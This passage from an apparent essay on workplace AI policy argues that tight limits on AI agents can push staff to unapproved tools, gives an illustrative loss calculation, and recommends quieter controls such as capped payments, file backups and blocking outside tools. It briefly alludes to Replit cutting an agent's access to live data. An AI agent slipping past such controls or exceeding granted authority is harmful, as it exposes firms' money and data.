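If employers restrict an AI tool that people love, some employees may secretly use another. Some developers even turned down paid work in METR's second trial because they would have had to do half of it without AI. The error log, planted tests and outside sign-off don't cover what an employee does with a private account on a phone, and the employee may also paste in the firm's data.

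Whether a restriction still pays depends on how many people leave. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an unrestricted agent causes expected losses of £100 per employee each month, a restricted one £20, and an unapproved one £500. If a share m of the staff move to the unapproved agent, the restriction reduces losses as long as

20 × (1 − m) + 500 × m < 100

which holds when m is below about 17%. If more than one employee in six defects, the firm would have been safer leaving the agent alone.

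This is a good argument against clumsy limits, but it applies much less to limits that people hardly notice. Lemkin, for example, kept using Replit after the company cut the agent's access to live data. A firm can likewise keep the chat window, the speed and the jokes while capping payments and saving a copy of every file. It can also block outside tools from connecting to its accounts, so employees can still ask a private chatbot for advice but can't give it any authority over the firm's money.
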